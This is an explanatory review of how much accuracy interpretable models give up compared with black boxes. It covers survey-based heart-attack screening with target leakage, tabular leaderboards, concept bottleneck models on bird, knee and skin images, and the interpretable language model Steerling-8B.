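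*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models on data from a 2022 US telephone survey. Of the 442,067 people in the data, 5.7% said they had ever had a heart attack, and the models had to identify these people from their other answers.

The ten included logistic regression (a weighted sum on the log-odds scale), an EBM, XGBoost, CatBoost (another boosted-tree method), an ordinary neural network and two tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained once on many tables, often artificial ones. It predicts outcomes in a new table by using rows with known outcomes as examples, without further training.

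Published models based on this survey often report an AUC of about 0.89. The researchers suspected target leakage, which occurs when the inputs include consequences of the outcome. Two of the 39 inputs were a chest scan and an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease. People often receive these because of a heart attack, so the inputs partly reveal the outcome. A screening programme looks for people with undiagnosed heart disease, so it would not have this information.

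With all 39 inputs, every model reached an AUC of about 0.89. Without two of those inputs, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, and the gap between the best and worst of the ten models was 0.0045. Removing the two inputs therefore changed the AUC about eleven times as much as switching from the best model to the worst. The table gives the results for five of the models, and its last two columns are calculated from their performance on the next year's survey.

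| Model | AUC with 39 inputs | AUC with 37 inputs | Missed per 10,000 people | False alarms per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 76 | 3,300 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 77 | 3,253 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 77 | 3,224 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 77 | 3,206 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 78 | 3,196 |

The researchers decided in advance to count the EBM as no worse than another model if its AUC was at most 0.005 lower. The EBM met this criterion against all nine alternatives. Logistic regression was also within 0.0035 of the best model, so more flexible models had little room to improve on it. The result is good evidence that using an interpretable model sacrificed almost no accuracy on this task, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where a simple weighted sum does badly.

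The models differed far more in computing time. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor, or about 0.013 seconds per person. The difference matters to someone who repeatedly scores a whole country, but a doctor scoring one patient would hardly notice it.

The interpretable model and the black box also both missed a larger share of heart attacks in women than in men. At the screening threshold, the EBM detected 89.0% of heart attacks in men but only 75.4% in women, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. Averaged over repeated runs, the EBM's gap was 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other inputs still carried information related to sex. When the researchers also adjusted the starting values for men and women, the gap fell to 1.0 point, but there were about 140 more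 false alarms per 10,000 people. Using separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well for XGBoost, but with the EBM a reviewer could see and undo exactly what the developers had changed.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the EBM to check post-hoc explanations, since they knew which inputs most affected its predictions. When they applied LIME to the EBM, LIME's top ten inputs included only about six of the true top ten.

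Every model's AUC fell by less than 0.002 on the 2023 survey. This was an easy test because the same organisation had asked similar questions in the same country. The survey also captured only heart attacks that people had survived and remembered. A model that recognises these people may be worse at predicting who will have a heart attack next year, which the study could not test.

### From AUC to missed cases

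The last two columns of the table come from a short calculation. In the 2023 survey, 5.44% of people reported a heart attack, or 544 in every 10,000. The researchers had set each model's threshold on the 2022 data so that it would detect at least 85% of such people. In 2023 the EBM detected 85.9% and missed 14.1%:

0.141 × 544 ≈ 77 people missed

It also wrongly flagged 3,253 of the other 9,456 people (34.4%). TabICL missed one more person and raised 57 fewer false alarms. Few clinics would choose a model on that basis if each false alarm led to a cheap blood test, but the reduction could be worthwhile if each led to an invasive examination.

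The AUC is the average share of cases a model detects across all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so it alone can't show how many people the model will miss at a given threshold. A model with an AUC 0.005 lower detects about 3 fewer of the 544 cases on average, or 0.5 percentage points.

However, the loss may be uneven across false-alarm rates. Suppose a clinic can follow up so few people that it must keep the false-alarm rate below 5%. If the two models differed only in that range, the average loss there would be 0.005/0.05, or 10 percentage points, and the clinic would miss about 54 more people per 10,000.

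An EBM could therefore pass Bin Tareaf and colleagues' test and still be much worse for that clinic. This is unlikely for the heart-attack data, because they also measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on how many of the people with the highest scores are true cases. The EBM scored 0.263, compared with 0.266 for CatBoost and 0.265 for TabICL. A hospital should still compare the models at the threshold it plans to use.

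### Boosted trees and foundation models on TabArena

EBMs do less well on public leaderboards. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a leaderboard that is still adding new methods. It rates them on the Elo scale, with a default random forest, which averages many decision trees, fixed at 1,000. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a method that leads another by 400 points should beat it on about 91% of datasets.

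*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report dated 31 October 2026, includes the full leaderboard, which covers 51 datasets and has 99 entries. Many entries are the same method with different settings. The best EBM entry ranked 58th. The last column below shows the expected share of datasets on which the EBM would do better, calculated from the ratings.

| Method | Rating at launch in 2025 | Rating in October 2026 | EBM expected to do better |
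|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated method | 1,569 | 1,957 | 2% |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | 1,489 | 1,400 | 30% |
| EBM, tuned and averaged | 1,292 | 1,254 | – |
| Random forest, default | 1,000 | 1,000 | 81% |

At launch, the leader was RealMLP, an ordinary neural network. By October 2026 it was Kumo-Tabular, and foundation models held the top ten places. EBMs have not fallen further behind CatBoost, so their gap to the leader has grown mainly because the best black boxes have improved. The same trend appears on TabBench V2, a set of classification tasks. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that newer foundation models win on accuracy there about 83% of the time.

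An Elo rating reflects how often a method wins, but not by how much. TabArena therefore also compares each method's error with that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 20.6% lower than the EBM's and 16.7% lower than CatBoost's. As a rough illustration, if an EBM has an AUC of 0.900 and its error is counted as 1 − 0.900 = 0.100, an error 20.6% lower corresponds to an AUC of about 0.921. On the same basis, CatBoost would have an AUC of about 0.905. In a population like the one in the heart-attack survey, raising the AUC from 0.900 to 0.921 would mean detecting about 11 more cases per 10,000 people, averaged over all false-alarm rates. This loss from using the EBM is much larger than the one Bin Tareaf and colleagues found.

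The studies' results differ partly because they tested different black boxes. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used TabICL and TabPFN v2, whose default versions have TabArena ratings of 1,303 and 1,246, close to the EBM's. The leading foundation models are rated about 650 points higher, and nobody has shown that an EBM would match them on the heart-attack data. The task also matters. CatBoost is well ahead of EBMs on TabArena but led them by only 0.0009 AUC on the survey.

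EBMs come closer to boosted trees on yes-or-no outcomes, which many medical decisions involve, than on numerical ones. CatBoost should beat the EBM about 64% of the time on TabArena's 38 classification datasets and about 89% of the time on its 13 regression datasets, though the second figure is uncertain because it rests on so few datasets. EBMs do best among the interpretable methods on regression in Billa and colleagues' study, but regression is also where they trail boosted trees most in TabArena.

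The overall ranking does not hold on every dataset. In the launch results, the tuned and averaged EBM had the best score of all methods on one dataset, while the tuned and averaged CatBoost, which ranked higher overall, was not the best on any. A hospital whose task resembled the dataset on which the EBM scored best would lose accuracy by choosing CatBoost.

Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets. In some of them, the test cases come from a later period or from different groups than the training cases, as they would when a hospital starts using a model. This makes BeyondArena a better guide to deployment than a benchmark that only splits data at random. Its 41 entries do not include EBMs, but they do include linear models, which rank near the bottom.

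### How the researcher affects the result

Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. The team that developed IGANN found that it could outperform EBMs, particularly on small datasets, whereas Billa and colleagues found EBMs stronger on regression. Billa and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of pairwise terms in the EBMs used in the earlier comparison.

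Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, describes Doohan and colleagues' analysis of comparisons in 143 papers. Differences between papers accounted for 76 to 97% of the variation in relative performance, depending on the measure. The blog attributes this to differences between research teams. But papers also use different datasets, so some of the variation probably comes from the tasks.

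Decisions about the data can matter more than the choice of model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues added artificial heart-attack cases to make up for the small number of real ones, a common practice in this field. This reduced the AUC from 0.843 to 0.809, a drop more than seven times the gap between the best and worst of their ten models. If a researcher did this for only one of two models, the comparison would not show which model was better.

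Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain CatBoost's lead over EBMs on TabArena. Even with default settings, CatBoost has a rating of 1,361, compared with 1,254 for the best EBM entry. That entry averages several tuned EBMs, which makes it harder to interpret than a single EBM. A single tuned EBM has a rating of 1,220, so the gap is slightly larger than the table shows for anyone who needs one set of curves.

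### Whether the interpretable models are easier to explain

These comparisons mostly count a model as interpretable because of its form, without checking whether people understand it. Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using models for two public-policy problems. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important input, and rate how well they understood it. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and people did not find the interpretable models easier to explain than the black boxes.

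Bell and colleagues suggest that more information about a model may confuse people and make them worse at such tasks. An EBM with 37 curves and a set of heat maps gives its users a lot of information, so it could match a black box in accuracy and still be no easier for a busy nurse to explain.

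## Accuracy tests on images

A concept bottleneck model can lose accuracy on images if its encoder predicts a concept incorrectly or if its list of concepts omits something that the label depends on. Researchers often measure this drop in accuracy on images of birds, knees and skin.

### The test sets

The Caltech-UCSD Birds set (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Online workers who were not bird experts marked 312 attributes in the photographs and often disagreed, for instance about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues settled these disagreements by majority vote within each species, then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had.

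Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-ray observations of knees from 4,172 patients. Radiologists had graded the severity of arthritis and recorded 18 other properties of the joint. The researchers dropped eight of these properties, which were too rare to learn and made the predicted grades less accurate. They also merged the two mildest grades, because the recorded properties could not separate them in most X-rays. Merging the grades probably made the test easier for the concept model, since an ordinary network might have learned to distinguish them using the image.

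The skin-lesion set, ISIC 2018, has about 10,000 training images and 1,500 test images in seven classes. Some classes are much more common than others, so researchers also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. A model that always chose the most common class would have a balanced accuracy of 14%.

### Results from 2020

Koh and colleagues compared concept models with ordinary networks on knee X-rays and bird photos. The knee column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on a 0-to-3 grading scale.

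| Model | Knee error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Concept model, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concept model, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Concept model, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |

When grading knee images, the best concept models had an error about 0.02 of a grade lower than the ordinary network's. Most of that gain probably came from the concept labels rather than the bottleneck, because an ordinary network also trained on those labels did nearly as well. When classifying birds, the best concept model made 2.4 more errors per hundred photographs than the ordinary network, and 3.7 more than the ordinary network also trained on concept labels.

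The concept model also needed less data on knees. With about a quarter of the training set, the sequentially trained version matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case, in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of the inputs and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. With a large training set, the excess error of an independently trained concept model, divided by that of an ordinary model, is at most

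((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the label and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the label, the ratio is at most 0.18. If the concepts are ten times as noisy as the label, this limit rises to 0.92 and the advantage may almost disappear. The calculation assumes that the concepts contain everything that determines the label. This is nearly true of arthritis grades, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign them, but bird species can differ in ways that the 112 attributes leave out.

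### Comparisons on equal terms

Newer concept models start from a backbone, a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Comparing a concept model with a black box is misleading if they have different backbones. Tapli and colleagues built a concept model on a recent backbone called Perception Encoder. On images of 100 kinds of everyday object, it reached 96.1% accuracy, and a black box on the same backbone reached 96.6%. A black box on ResNet-50, an older backbone, reached 91.3%, and comparing the concept model with that one would make it look 4.8 percentage points better.

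The number of concepts also affects accuracy. De Santis and colleagues compared models with the same number of contributing concepts, using the 95% measure described earlier. The table gives results for their method, which extracts concepts from the trained black box. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many more errors the five-concept model made than the black box.

| Task | Black box | 5 concepts | Average over 5 to 30 concepts | Extra errors with 5 concepts |
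|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 13% |
| Skin lesions, accuracy | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 32% |
| Skin lesions, balanced accuracy | 75.4% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 21% |
| 1,000 kinds of object | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 17% |

The loss of accuracy is largest on skin lesions. The five-concept model would mislabel about 66 more lesions per 1,000 than the black box. Missing a melanoma matters far more than mistaking one harmless kind of lesion for another, so the seriousness of these extra errors depends on which lesions are mislabeled.

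An older label-free method classified birds with 58.1% accuracy when it used five concepts, but averaged 71.1% across settings from 5 to 30 concepts. A researcher could therefore report a 13-point advantage for one method only because its explanations used more concepts. Some of the accuracy gained from extra concepts may also not come from their meanings, because random words did about as well as real concepts on birds once ten or more contributed.

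Stammer and colleagues found a much smaller gap. Across six image sets, their concept models were on average 0.4 percentage points less accurate than black boxes with the same backbone. The concept models were better than the black box at classifying 102 kinds of flower, and came within two points of it on dog breeds and skin lesions. The concept models used 145 concepts on average. On skin lesions, a model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy, far more than a dermatologist could check during an appointment.

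The black boxes in this comparison were also easier to match in accuracy, because Stammer and colleagues trained only a small network on top of a fixed, general-purpose backbone, and the result was weak on skin lesions. De Santis and colleagues trained their backbone on images of lesions, as a developer of a medical product probably would, so the larger accuracy gap they found is the better guide for a hospital.

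### What a side channel costs

Adding a side channel can remove the gap, but the concepts then no longer fully explain the label. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) propose measuring this by running the model twice on each image, once normally and once with the side channel's output replaced by a value that does not depend on the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images that get the same label both times. If 600 of 1,000 images keep their label, the score is 60%, and for the other 400 the concepts alone would have led to a different label.

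Debot and Marra tested several designs on two image tasks. In one, the models predicted labels such as "young" for photographs of celebrities, using attributes such as grey hair. In the other, they added pairs of handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digits, where the side channel is unnecessary because the two digits determine the sum.

They then added a penalty to training for every disagreement between the two runs. The developer sets the size of the penalty, and so chooses how much accuracy to give up to reduce use of the side channel. A mild reduction can lower accuracy only slightly. In a weighted-sum model for the celebrity photographs, accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it, while much of the total weight moved from the side channel to the concepts. These figures compare the most accurate model of each kind, so they do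 not show how much accuracy would be lost by removing the side channel completely.

On the digits, the result depended on the label predictor. Models with a neural network as the predictor stayed accurate without the side channel. Models with a weighted sum were accurate only when they depended completely on the side channel, and those independent of it were very inaccurate. A weighted sum can't represent some combinations of concepts, such as "exactly one of these two is present", so the model passed them through the side channel. Even with a complete list of concepts, a developer may therefore have to accept either a predictor or a side channel that people can't read.

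### Learning from a black box

Distillation trains a concept model to imitate a more accurate black-box teacher while also learning the correct labels. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph of a robin an 80% probability of being a robin and a 15% probability of being a thrush. The correct label is only "robin", but the teacher's probabilities also contain the information that this robin looks a little like a thrush. Tapli and colleagues use a linear classifier on the same backbone as the teacher, and minimise

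α × (label error + penalty on the weights) + β × (difference from the teacher's probabilities)

On images of 100 kinds of object, distillation raised the concept model's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, closing about a third of the gap to the teacher's 91.3%. On Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, closing only about an eighth of the gap to the teacher's 47.3%.

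Tapli and colleagues train the concept encoder before distillation, so the teacher affects only the weights that turn concept scores into labels. Distillation therefore adds no hidden path to the label. The weights can still use any extra information in the scores, however, and Tapli and colleagues say researchers need to check distilled models for leakage.

Better concept scores raised accuracy more than the teacher did. Tapli and colleagues' encoder learns to reproduce scores from a separate network that measures how well an image matches a phrase. On the ResNet-50 backbone, switching that network from SAIL to SigLIP raised accuracy on the 100 objects from 85.6% to 90.1%. The remaining gap was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 on Perception Encoder.

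### Concepts chosen by machine

De Santis and colleagues' results suggest that part of the accuracy gap comes from concept lists that suit people better than they suit the data. In a test on skin lesions with five concepts, their extracted concepts gave 72.8% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for the best method that took its concepts from a language model. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar method that also filters the extracted concepts, keeping only those that a language model rates as visible, useful for telling classes apart and free of shortcuts such as the background.

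The developer gives up some control over what the concepts mean. De Santis and colleagues checked their concept scores against labels from GPT-4.1, which had also named the concepts. The average AUC was 0.90 on birds and 0.81 on skin lesions, but only 0.67 for the worst tenth of the skin concepts. GPT-4.1 can mislabel images, so a dermatologist might agree with the scores less often than GPT-4.1 did.

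### Accurate labels from wrong concepts

A concept model can also close the gap by using concepts that are absent from the image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tested for this on the birds, using all 312 attributes and the labels for each photograph. They combine three quantities. Accuracy is the share of correct final labels. Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, so a high value means a short explanation. Precision is the share of active concepts that people had marked as present. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three:

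Clarity = 3 / (1/accuracy + 1/sparsity + 1/precision)

Clarity is the harmonic mean of accuracy, sparsity and precision, so it is low if any one of them is low. With an accuracy of 0.9, a sparsity of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.63, but Clarity would be 0.25.

The table shows three of their models on the same backbone, each at the setting that gave it the highest Clarity. One takes its concept scores from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The other two learned their scores from human labels and differ in how they select the active concepts.

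| Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.2% | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |
| Human labels, looser selection | 80.0% | 0.843 | 0.339 | 0.56 |
| Human labels, stricter selection | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |

The CLIP model was the most accurate, but it used about 51 attributes per bird, of which only about 8 were right. Its scores barely distinguished attributes that were present from those that were absent (AUC 0.565), yet the model could still identify the species from them. The stricter model used about 11 attributes, of which about 6 were right. Its explanations were more truthful, but its accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower. Part of that gap comes from the source of the scores, since the gap between the two models that learned from human labels was 2.5 points.

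The loss of accuracy was larger on photographs of scenes. The most accurate model on the same backbone reached 65.1% accuracy with a precision of 0.10, while the model with the highest Clarity reached 56.4% with a precision of 0.35. Even at the higher precision, about two-thirds of the concepts in a typical explanation were wrong.

Clarity has weaknesses as a measure. Five active concepts give a sparsity of 0.90 if the list has 50 concepts and 0.99 if it has 500, although the reader has the same five to check. Precision also ignores omissions, so a model that named two correct attributes and missed twenty would have perfect precision. Panousis and Marcos found a correlation of 0.97 between Clarity and how confident 50 participants were that a model had classified an image correctly, but people's confidence may be misplaced.

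### When the images change

All the comparisons so far used test images similar to the training images. Concept models may have an advantage when conditions change, because a concept such as "black wings" can mean the same thing in a new setting. Koh and colleagues tested this by cutting the birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against one kind of background, such as a forest path, and for the test they shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the best concept models misidentified 48.2%.

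The concept models relied less on the background because several species share each attribute. If black-winged birds appear in forests, in coffee shops and on beaches during training, the background is a poor clue to whether a bird has black wings. The concept models had an advantage, but they still got nearly half the birds wrong.

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, ran a similar test on chest X-rays and skin lesions. They built ten training sets in which the diagnosis was correlated with an irrelevant factor such as sex, age, race or hospital. For example, if the sick patients in training were all men and the healthy ones all women, the test set would have sick women and healthy men. The performance of existing models fell by more than 63% on average.

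The concept model KnoBo takes its concepts from medical literature. A language model generates questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" from textbooks or PubMed, a database of medical research. A separate classifier for each question learns from images paired with written reports. The language model also labels each concept as raising or lowering the probability of a diagnosis, and training penalises weights that depart from these labels. On the reversed test sets, KnoBo performed 41.8% better than fine-tuned black boxes on X-rays and 22.9% better on skin lesions. On images that resembled the training data, it performed only slightly worse than they did.

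This is the best evidence that a concept model can be more accurate than a black box on medical images, but the bottleneck may not explain all of the advantage. The concept classifiers learned from a separate collection of images and reports, which may not have contained the misleading link between the diagnosis and, for example, sex. A black box trained with the same reports might have made up some of the difference. Yang and colleagues also mention another bottleneck model that did well on unfamiliar X-rays but much worse on familiar ones, so robustness can come with lower accuracy on familiar images.

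A complete reversal is also much more severe than most changes a hospital will encounter. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI scans from 13 European centres. When researchers trained a model on scans from one manufacturer or protocol and tested it on others, the AUC fell by 0.05 on average. KnoBo's large advantage on reversed data does not show how much of such a drop it would prevent.

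Doctors may not be able to make up the difference in accuracy by correcting a model's concepts. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that such corrections often require specialist knowledge and do not consistently improve results on medical images that differ from the training images.

### Which tasks have a gap

Borra and colleagues write that transparent models often lack the capacity for imaging data. This is a fair description of linear models and decision trees applied to pixels. It fits concept models less well, because their encoders are deep networks, and their accuracy losses vary widely between tasks.

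The accuracy gap is close to zero when experts already define the label by properties they can name and have recorded, as with arthritis grades. It can also be under one percentage point for common objects with a strong backbone. With about five concepts per decision, the gap is around three points for birds and between five and seven for skin lesions. The gap is the largest of these for scenes, at 12 points on Places365 even after distillation, perhaps because it is hard to list the visible properties that make a room a waiting room.

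These figures for concept models don't apply to prototype networks, which have no list of concepts that could be incomplete. A hospital that wanted to use a prototype network to read mammograms would have to compare it with a black-box model on the same scans.

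## Interpretable-by-design language models

Writing text is harder than classifying images for a model that has to work through named concepts. A language model has to respond to requests on any subject, and it writes each response by choosing tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of about 100,000. People can list the attributes that tell bird species apart, but nobody can list in advance every concept a language model might need. Earlier concept bottlenecks for text avoided this problem by doing one narrow task. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, mentions one that handled news stories with categories such as sport, business and technology.

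Interpretable language models also face strong competition, because the most capable language models are all black boxes. The most ambitious attempt to build an interpretable one is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) called it the largest publicly available interpretable-by-design language model.

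### Building the list of concepts

To build its list of concepts, Guide Labs used a language model to attach about 500 million free-form tags to 44 million short passages from web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code. The developers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. Another model then labelled the 11 billion passages of the training data with these concepts.

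To check whether the concepts made sense to people, the developers showed nine annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. The annotators recognised a concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. They then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing whether software or a person had written them. On a five-point scale, the software's names averaged 3.98 and the human-written names averaged 3.50. The software therefore names concepts well, but the study did not test whether Steerling-8B uses a concept in the way its name suggests.

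### From concepts to the next word

Like most language models, Steerling-8B has a transformer, a many-layered neural network that turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers for each position. This list is the hidden state, h. An ordinary model computes the score of every possible token directly from h. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from the known concepts, and u comes from about 101,000 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is what remains. Each concept has a fixed list of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies that list by the concept's activation, a number between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position.

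The last step is linear, so each token's score, or logit, is also a sum:

logit of token y = k·w_y + u·w_y + ε·w_y

where w_y is a list of weights for that token. In this invented example, the model is completing "A patient with chest pain should go to the …".

| Source | "hospital" | "office" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept: emergency medicine | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Known concept: workplaces | +0.3 | +1.4 |
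| A discovered concept | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Residual | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Logit | 4.0 | 2.9 |

The model makes "hospital" about three times (e^1.1) as probable as "office". Removing the emergency medicine term would lower the logit for "hospital" to 1.9 and the logit for "office" to 3.1, making "office" the more probable word. This calculation is exact, whereas a post-hoc explanation would estimate what mattered.

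Unlike most language models, Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills in the tokens it is most confident about first. Because the model learned what a blank means during training, a user can measure a prompt word's influence by comparing the word with a blank. The system can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output, but Guide Labs does not claim that those passages caused the output.

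### The residual path

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo of Guide Labs, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through known or discovered concepts. The June report shows that this restriction reduced accuracy in a smaller model. Without a residual, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with a residual and 25% for guessing.

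The residual makes the three parts sum to exactly h, so the concept module no longer blocks any information. The residual works like the side channels described earlier. To limit the model's use of it, the developers randomly switched it off during training.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that the concept module supplies over 84% of the contributions to each token's score, and that removing the residual from the trained model had little effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the residual contributes little to the model's predictions. But the 84% combines known and discovered concepts. In the table above, concepts supply 90% of the score for "hospital", two-thirds of that from known concepts. If the known concepts supplied only +0.2 and the discovered ones +3.4, the figure would still be 90%, but a reader would learn much less from the breakdown.

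### Benchmark scores

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. The table compares its average scores, in per cent, with those of other open models of similar size. The last column comes from the August version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which added a model trained to follow instructions. Guide Labs compiled all these comparisons itself.

| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Base model, seven tests | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
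|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs describes the base model as within about 10% of the other models on average, which is roughly right. The instruction-tuned version is much further behind most of them. LLaDA is the most similar competitor, because it also fills in blanks and used only about twice as much compute. It leads by 10 points in one comparison and 21 in the other.

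Interpretability may not explain all of this gap. The developers found that they had hidden too much of the text in the later part of training and had included too little mathematics and code. A shorter second stage of training partly corrected these problems and raised the average on another set of tests from 32% to 42%.

All these models perform far worse than the best models of late 2026. The instruction-tuned Steerling-8B solved 49% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a far more difficult test. Steerling-8B is a small model trained on a small budget, so the gap is weak evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance, but anyone choosing a model today would have to accept the weaker performance.

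### What happens as the models grow

To isolate the effect of the concept module, Guide Labs trained small models with and without it on the same data. The models with the module had a slightly higher prediction error, and the difference did not grow with compute. Guide Labs concludes that interpretability increases prediction error by a small, fixed amount at any scale.

This conclusion is broader than the evidence for it. The report describes the comparison as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists differ by a factor of about 50, and the largest is about 1/250 of what Steerling-8B used. Nobody trained an eight-billion-parameter version without concepts. The smallest models also distort the trend, because the concept module made up 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model. The developers used their small models to predict an error of 2.61 for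 Steerling-8B, and the actual error was 2.72, slightly worse than predicted.

Guide Labs also reports that interpretability improves with scale on four measures. As compute increased, the models detected the labelled concepts more accurately, kept known and discovered concepts more separate, and relied less on the residual. The words that each concept promoted also matched its name better. Training directly rewarded the first two improvements and encouraged the third, so larger models may simply have become better at what they were trained to do. The fourth is more informative because the training objective for these small models did not reward it. A language model rated the match between promoted words and concept names at 3.77 out of 5 for the base version of Steerling-8B.

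### Whether the concepts do the work

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model on concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The design partly addresses this objection, because removing any concept's term from the sum that determines the next token changes the logits by a known amount.

But the sum explains only the last step. The 32 transformer layers before it may already have determined the advice, and then activated "emergency medicine" because the advice is about an emergency. A reader would then learn the topic of the answer but not the reason for it. The June report says that its guarantee covers particular questions about an output and does not make the whole model understandable.

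Guide Labs tested the effect of concepts by steering, which means pushing the model towards a concept while it writes. A language model then scored how clearly the text expressed the concept and how well it read. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts, which were less common, never became active however strongly the developers steered. Additional training on steering raised the combined score from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, which was no better than the 1.16 the earlier version scored when the developers described the concept in the prompt. Steering also changes the hidden state inside the transformer, so a successful result would not show that the model normally reasons with the concept.

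An outside test on a medical task was less encouraging. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Steerling-8B on 400 written cases and patient messages. Doctors had judged that 144 of them involved a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and the model detected 51 of these. For each case, the researchers then changed the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard and had the model answer again. The table gives results for the cases that doctors wrote for the study.

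| Change to the concepts | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high level typical of correct detections | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Editing the relevant concepts was no better than editing random ones. Switching hazard concepts off corrected about as many missed hazards as switching them on, although it should have made the model miss more.

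Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. The remaining 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is about 27, roughly the number that the design allows to contribute, so this finding does not support their view that the concepts contribute almost nothing. A more likely problem is that the model could hardly do the task. It flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases, so almost any disturbance might have flipped its answers. The test is weak evidence that the concepts have no effect, but good evidence that a clinician could not have repaired this model's triage by editing them.

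### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers have tried a different approach, which simplifies the network's wiring and needs no list of concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then looked for circuits, which are small parts of the network that can do a particular task by themselves, such as completing a string in computer code. They found each circuit by removing everything the task did not need.

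On average, the circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary transformers with a similar prediction error. Many of the neurons in these circuits corresponded to recognisable concepts. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so the network depended on it.

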